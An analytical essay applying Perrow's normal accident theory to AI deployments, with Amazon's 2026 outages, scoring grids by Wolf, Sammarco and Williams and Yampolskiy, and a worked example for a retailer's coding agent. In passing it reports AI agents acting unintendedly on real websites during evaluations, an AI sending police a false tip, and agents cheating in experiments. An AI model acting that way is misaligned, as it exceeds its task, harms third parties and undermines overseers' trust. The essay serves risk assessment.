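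Agents can also go wrong together without affecting one another, as when two copies of a model at companies that have no contact make the same mistake on the same day. In Perrow's scheme, their shared model is a common-mode connection and belongs in the table on complexity. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) examines a smart grid, an electricity network run with the help of software, in which herding by trading agents makes the market volatile. These agents are also coupled, because each one's trades can change the price to which the others respond.

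### Amazon's outages of March 2026

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026. In one of them, shoppers could not reach the checkout, their account information or product prices for six hours (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*).

Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note for a meeting of Amazon's engineers, which described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each fault affected a large part of the business. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, along with new uses of AI that lacked fully established safeguards. The Financial Times, which saw two versions of the note, reported that the reference to AI-assisted changes had been deleted before the meeting.

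Amazon replied that the incidents were unrelated and that only one involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company added that none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

Part of this disagreement is about scope. The note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of the previous year, while Amazon's count covers about a week. An engineer who acts on an AI tool's advice has also arguably made an "AI-assisted" change, even if a person wrote all the code. Neither point explains the deletion. The site Last Week in AWS openly scorns the distinction between writing bad code and giving bad advice. The distinction does matter little for coupling, because either can bring down a checkout.

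Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* may be wrong to call the advice a hallucination, a term for content that a model makes up. If the wiki was out of date, a tool could have read it accurately and still given bad advice.

By Perrow's markers, the live shop appears more tightly coupled than the process of changing it. The shop could not wait, since customers who cannot see a price or pay may buy elsewhere, and Wharton lists lost orders among the results. Purchases also follow a fairly fixed order, so a fault in pricing or accounts can block the payment that follows. The engineer could presumably have delayed the change, unless he or she was already dealing with an emergency. Engineers also have more freedom in how they make changes and can, for example, try one on a small part of a site before releasing it everywhere.

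The two cases also differ in whether alternatives were available. Shoppers had no obvious other way to buy from Amazon while the checkout was down, and nothing could quickly replace the shop. The engineer could have looked for a newer document or asked a knowledgeable colleague, who could easily have stood in for the AI tool.

Slack in personnel is harder to judge. Amazon had laid off about 14,000 corporate employees in October and another 16,000 in January, and Roytburg mentions these cuts alongside the outages. Nobody has shown that those employees would have caught the faults, and most of the people laid off in October were middle managers.

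The main buffer against bad advice was apparently the engineer's own judgement, the kind of unplanned protection that Perrow thought designers relied on too readily. Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the site's infrastructure, seems to have reached a similar conclusion. Internal documents that CNBC obtained include his plan for "controlled friction" in changes to the most critical parts of the shop, which would be a designed-in buffer. Wharton writes that Amazon then added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes, but Amazon calls reports of new approval requirements false.

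On these readings, the live shop was tightly coupled, mostly because of the nature of a shop. The process for changing it was tightly coupled only to the extent that Amazon let one person's decision reach so many customers so quickly.

### Coupling by choice

Much of the coupling in an AI deployment comes from similar decisions. Maas thought AI was arguably easier to reconfigure than a nuclear plant, and he recommended reducing its coupling where possible, limiting its speed or autonomy outside its intended environments, and using a variety of AI designs. Organisations can just as easily tighten the coupling. HiddenCove describes drug manufacturers that approve batches in real time to save on inventory, which removes the time quality staff had to investigate an ambiguous result.

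In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding the unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. This loosened the coupling between the evaluations and outside systems. The company could do this with a single central decision because evaluations can be delayed, whereas Amazon could hardly have closed its shop while it reviewed its use of AI.

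But being able to stop something helps little until somebody notices the problem. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable". The evaluations could have been paused during those two months as easily as in October.

Replacing a model usually takes longer than disconnecting it. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) covers a report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees. American companies are adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights, the files that contain a trained model. The chairs warned that removing these models later would take years. Their examples include Airbnb and DoorDash.

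The chairs regard the models as a security risk and want to bar them from federal contract work, so their estimate is part of an argument for acting early. It also covers many companies at once, and a single firm might switch much faster. But switching takes work even when another model is available. Reid and colleagues advise retesting any agent after an update, because a new version of a model can change the behaviour of a whole group of agents. A different model would presumably need at least as much testing.

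Perrow's marker on substitutes is mainly about what people can find within hours during an emergency. A company that has already tested a second model on its own work has a designed-in substitute. A company without one may have no safe way to switch models that day, even if there are a dozen capable ones on the market. Downloadable models loosen one connection, because a company that runs its own copy does not depend on the developer's servers. But one reason companies adopt these models is that they are easy to customise, and a replacement would have to reproduce every customisation the business has come to need.

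## Attempts to turn the tables into scores

Applying Perrow's markers to a real system takes judgement at every row, and two careful people could classify the same online shop differently. In *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins called the theory's concepts ill-defined and criticised "the absence of criteria for measuring complexity and coupling". He thought this left serious doubt about which accidents the theory covers. He also thought the theory covers very few accidents and has little to offer policymakers.

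### Counting the states of a refinery

Frederick Wolf supplied criteria for one industry, American oil refining. His *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) notes that researchers had rarely tested the theory since 1984.

Wolf treated a refinery as a set of processing units joined by pipes, with points where staff monitor or control the flow, pressure and temperature. His index of complexity is the number of different states the whole refinery could be in:

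C = the product of all Q(i, j, k),

where Q(i, j, k) is the number of possible states of parameter k at point j in unit i. Suppose each point has three parameters, and each parameter can be low, normal or high. One point then has 27 possible states, two points have 729, and ten have about 200 trillion. For coupling, Wolf used the type of process. He counted continuous processes as tighter than batch processes, which allow more freedom in timing and order.

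Wolf applied these measures to 36 refineries that operated between 1992 and 1997. According to the summary in Sammarco's *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (2005), refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous materials and more fires and explosions. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow credited Wolf and a co-author, Berniker, with measuring both properties effectively and extending the theory.

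This result supports Perrow's theory less strongly than it appears to. Perrow warned against inferring complexity from the number of parts, but Wolf's index multiplies with every point added. A larger refinery also has more pipes and valves that can leak, so the index could correlate with accidents even if no parts interacted unexpectedly. Perrow's claim is also about the kind of accident a system has, while a count of releases and fires includes ordinary component failures.

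In *Normal accident theory validated*, Wolf (2002) studied 70 refineries from 1993 to 1997. He found a relationship between a refinery's available resources and its accidental releases (p = .01, so chance alone would produce a relationship this strong about one time in a hundred). He suggested that tight coupling may come partly from managers' budget decisions as well as from the process itself. *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, a companion study of the same size and period, found no significant link between releases and capital spending on health, environment and safety. Spare resources in general may therefore matter more than money set aside for safety, although a sample of 70 could easily miss a modest effect.

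### Measuring software from its requirements

Wolf's index works only for refineries. Sammarco, an electrical engineer at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, wanted measures that designers could apply to computer systems before anyone wrote the software. He chose three of Perrow's markers: interconnected subsystems, common-mode connections and interacting control parameters. All three concern complexity, so his measures don't cover coupling.

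Sammarco drew the system's requirements as a graph in which each variable is a point and an arrow joins two variables when the value of one depends on the other. The number of arrows leaving a point indicates common-mode connections, and the number arriving indicates control parameters. To measure interconnection, he counted the independent paths through the graph. In his examples, four variables in a simple chain have one such path, and the same four have five when more arrows connect them. This measure partly avoids the problem with Wolf's index, because the count can rise while the number of parts stays the same.

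Sammarco proposed 15 measures of this kind and tested them with a simulated controller for office lights, which kept a room at a constant brightness as the daylight changed. Thirty-two volunteers from his institute carried out three tasks, each in a simpler and a more complex version. They rated how predictable, observable and usable the system was on scales from 1 to 5, and he combined their ratings with observers' notes. He discarded four people's answers because their almost uniformly high ratings contradicted what the observers had seen.

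The remaining 28 people found the complex version harder to follow. On the first task, the median predictability score was 4.38 for the simpler version and 2.42 for the complex one. The gap in observability was smaller, 4.38 against 3.79. Five of the 15 measures correlated with the ratings, though the other ten had seemed just as reasonable in theory. A count of independent paths around critical variables had the strongest correlation.

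Sammarco did not measure accidents, so his experiment cannot show how often confusion leads to harm. Confusion is still a plausible warning sign, because confused operators made the accident at Three Mile Island worse. He also acknowledged that he had tested only one system, on a fairly uniform group of mostly engineers.

The method would only partly carry over to AI agents. A company could graph which agents can read or change which files, and count the arrows. But in Vaid's experiments, the label "accepted" on a teammate's code greatly increased cheating, and adding that label would not change the graph's arrow from the shared record to the agent.

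### A grid for AI systems

In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) rely on an assessor's judgement instead of counting. The assessor first chooses "targets", the things the AI's output can affect. In a chemical plant, a target could be the signal to a valve, the flow through it or the reaction downstream. Williams and Yampolskiy recommend scoring several targets of very different sizes.

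Four indicators then help the assessor judge whether people could step in before an accident:

- *Time delay* is roughly how long the AI's output takes to affect the target: seconds, hours or days.
- *Observability* runs from 0, for a black box, to 5, for a system whose relevant workings are trivial to understand.
- *Human attention* is the time per day that operators spend watching the system when nothing seems wrong, or the time between checks.
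- *Correctability* runs from 0 to 5. It is high if people can switch the AI off without disruption or a backup can quickly take over.

The recommendations follow directly from these indicators. If the delay is very short and either observability or attention is poor, the system needs extra oversight. If correctability is low and the system cannot go offline, it needs a backup that does not use AI.

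For each target, the assessor also estimates how much damage a malicious person in control of it could do. The risk of a system accident comes from a grid:

| Coupling | Linear interaction | Moderate interaction | Complex interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | Medium | High | Catastrophic |
| **Medium** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Low** | Low | Low | Medium |

A second grid combines the energy in the system with the "knowledge gap", which is wide when people use a technology on a large scale before they understand it well. Each combination gives a level of damage and a number for the most distant victims, who may be operators (1), other staff and users (2), bystanders (3), or future generations (4).

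Williams and Yampolskiy ask for coupling and complexity to be scored from 1 to 5, but the grid has only three levels for each, and they don't explain how to convert the scores. They also describe the grid's output as the risk of a system accident in one place and as the severity of the accident in another. The grid rates both a dam, which is tightly coupled and linear, and a university, which is loosely coupled and complex, as medium. That makes some sense for the risk of a system accident but none for severity, because a burst dam can kill thousands of people and a failure in running a university is unlikely to.

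### A vacuum cleaner, a spaceship and a chatbot

Williams and Yampolskiy tried their method on the Roomba robot vacuum; HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*; and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users manipulated into producing hate speech in 2016.

| Target | Coupling and interaction | System accident risk | Damage to others | Maximum damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
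| Roomba: movement | Medium, moderate | Medium | Low, users | $200 |
| Roomba: clean floors | Low, linear | Low | Low, users | $0 |
| HAL: life support | High, moderate | High | Low, users | Over $10 billion and 4 lives |
| HAL: navigation | Low, moderate | Low | Medium, bystanders | Over $10 billion and 4 lives |
| HAL: dealings with the crew | Medium, complex | High | Medium, future generations | $5 billion |
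| Tay: tweets | High, complex | Catastrophic | Low, users | Loss of reputation |

Tay therefore ranks above a spaceship's life support, although in the discussion of Tay the risk is only "high". The ranking is defensible if the column covers only the chance of a surprising accident, because thousands of strangers trying to provoke a chatbot are probably less predictable than cabin air pressure. But a manager who saw the word "catastrophic" would naturally deal with Tay first.

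The ratings for damage to others don't correct this impression, though they should. HAL's life support gets a low rating even though four people could die, because the energy scale suits explosions and radiation. Life support uses little energy, but people die without air. HAL's conversations with the crew are rated as a threat to future generations, because any wide knowledge gap leads to that result in the second grid.

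Some of the other judgements are doubtful too. Tay received only 2 out of 5 for correctability, although Microsoft could switch it off with no practical downside, which should earn a high score by the paper's own definition. The Roomba's rating for maximum damage proved too low. A footnote reports that a similar robot became tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to free the person.

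For any target the grid rates at medium risk or above, Williams and Yampolskiy recommend reducing complexity and adding central control around the AI. Yet in their own account of Perrow's dilemma, centralising a system makes it less complex and more tightly coupled, which moves it one step left and one step up on the grid. Every such move leaves the risk rating unchanged. For example, a system with medium coupling and complex interaction moves to high coupling and moderate interaction, and its risk is high in both positions. Central control lowers the rating only where coupling is already at the grid's highest level, or where it reduces complexity without tightening the coupling.

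### AI on Perrow's own chart

*Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, a 2023 essay by the language technology researchers Federico Bianchi, Amanda Cercas Curry and Dirk Hovy, is less ambitious. They added two points to Perrow's chart, one for current AI and one for future models. They regarded current AI as complex partly because GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which repeats the mistake of judging complexity by size. Their better argument is that older machine translation programs worked in separate stages, with checks that could catch an error before it spread, while newer ones do everything in a single network without these checks.

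Bianchi and colleagues judged that AI was not yet tightly coupled, because few systems connected one model to another. But their essay also describes children ordering toys through Amazon's Alexa without their parents realising, and takes this as a sign of how tightly voice assistants are coupled to services such as credit cards. A single point for all of AI cannot show such differences between deployments.

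They also added two properties to Perrow's framework. *Availability* means that almost anyone can obtain and run a model, whereas few people can build a reactor. *Incompleteness* means that a model works only up to a certain level of accuracy and may fail in unfamiliar conditions. Neither property makes a given system more complex or more tightly coupled. Availability increases the number of systems, and a rare accident becomes likely when there are enough of them. Incompleteness makes individual failures more common, so they have more chances to combine.

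The essay's judgement about coupling is now out of date, because companies can connect AI agents in chains and agents can act on live systems through software tools. The essay also assumed that AI could not start on tasks outside its design, which is hard to reconcile with Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police. Current AI now needs a spread of points instead of a single one, with some deployments close to where the essay expected future models to be.

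More recent work has not produced a better scale. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws on Perrow to sort six risks by whether harm follows a linear or a non-linear path. Chin classes gradual loss of control and geopolitical conflict as non-linear, and cyberattacks and the sudden takeover of society by an AI as linear. Chin concedes that the categories are subjective and attaches no probabilities to them. It would be hard to call a cyberattack linear if it set off unexpected failures across a power grid. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, analyse how AI failures could end in extinction but deliberately assign no calibrated scores.

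### Scoring a retailer's coding agent

The 2021 grid is still the easiest of these methods to apply to a current deployment. If a coding agent can change a retailer's live systems and the target is the checkout, the time delay is seconds or minutes. Observability might be 2, since engineers can read the agent's code but cannot trace why the agent wrote it. Attention is poor if somebody looks at the logs only once a day. Correctability might be 4 for the code, because engineers can restore an earlier version, but lower for orders already placed at the wrong price. The short delay and poor attention are reasons for more oversight even before anyone uses the grid.

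Coupling is high, because a faulty change stops sales at once and customers have no other way to pay. Interaction is complex, because the checkout depends on prices, stock and accounts, and the agent may act on outdated information, as an engineer did in one of Amazon's outages. The result is catastrophic. It falls if the retailer changes the deployment, and it also falls if the assessor merely draws the system's boundary somewhere else:

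| What the assessor scores | Coupling | Interaction | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout; the agent releases changes alone | High | Complex | Catastrophic |
| Checkout; an engineer must approve each change | Medium | Complex | High |
| Checkout; approved changes reach 1 percent of shoppers for a day before the rest | Low | Complex | Medium |
| All the retailer's sales, including physical shops; the agent releases changes alone | Medium | Complex | High |
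| Only the agent and its stored code, before release | Low | Complex | Medium |

The approval step and the trial on a few shoppers make customers safer. In the last two rows, only the description has changed. The result for all sales is lower because customers can still buy in person, and the result for the stored code is lower because a bad change does no harm while it waits.

An approval step's lower score is justified only while engineers have time to read each change and do read it. That may not last, because everyday practice can slowly move away from written procedure, which Williams and Yampolskiy describe as "practical drift". The retailer would therefore need to score the agent again based on what people actually do.

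None of these versions falls below medium risk, because the interaction remains complex. To reduce the risk further, the retailer would have to simplify the agent's job, for instance by letting it edit only product descriptions in a fixed format. With moderate interaction and low coupling, the risk would be low.

Bianchi and colleagues recommended a similar approval step, a confirmation screen, for a car controlled through a language model. The step suits a shop better, because a retailer can usually wait an hour for a change to its website, while a driver has no time to confirm an emergency stop.

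The problem of boundaries is not limited to this grid. Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, argue that the same event can either be a normal accident or not, depending on how people define the system. Williams and Yampolskiy recommend repeating the analysis with different boundaries, which at least makes the problem visible. But a retailer that is free to choose among the results can pick the lowest. It would be safer to draw the boundary wide enough to include the people who could be harmed, and to keep the same boundary when comparing versions.

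### Agreement between raters and comparison with incidents

Another basic check is to have two people score the same deployments without consulting each other. Suppose they agree on 70 out of 100, and each rates 10 as low, 30 as medium, 40 as high and 20 as catastrophic. If they had assigned those ratings at random, they would still have agreed on about 30, because

0.1² + 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.30.

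Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, removes this element of luck:

(0.70 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.57.

A value of 0.57 usually counts as moderate. A much lower one would mean that the score depended more on the rater than on the deployment. Raters are likely to disagree, because Williams and Yampolskiy call the difference between linear and complex interaction "ultimately subjective", and a process that baffles a newcomer may look linear to an experienced operator. Hindsight can also change a score. On a separate scale for the danger that an AI will escape its limits, they gave HAL a 2 based on the events of the film, but thought a fair score beforehand would have been 0, because its engineers had called it perfectly safe.

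Raters can also agree on a wrong score, for example if both judge complexity by the number of parameters. Such errors can be found only by comparing the scores with incidents, and the comparison has to include deployments where nothing went wrong. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow criticises investigators who blame an accident on the conditions they find afterwards without checking for plants that had the same conditions and no accident. Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed 92 incidents in a public database and found that only eight involved malicious intent. A database of failures cannot show how often a type of deployment fails, because it leaves out the deployments that worked.

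A proper test would fix the boundaries and score many deployments in advance, then follow them all for a set period. People who did not know the scores would decide which incidents were system accidents. This would partly answer another objection from Silvast and Kelman, that a record without accidents can never disprove the theory because one may still happen. If deployments rated catastrophic had no more system accidents than those rated medium, that would be evidence against the score and, to some extent, the theory behind it.

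Such a test would need a lot of data. If system accidents made up 5 percent of AI accidents, the low end of Perrow's estimate for nuclear plants, researchers would have to collect about 400 accidents to find 20 of the kind the grid is supposed to predict.
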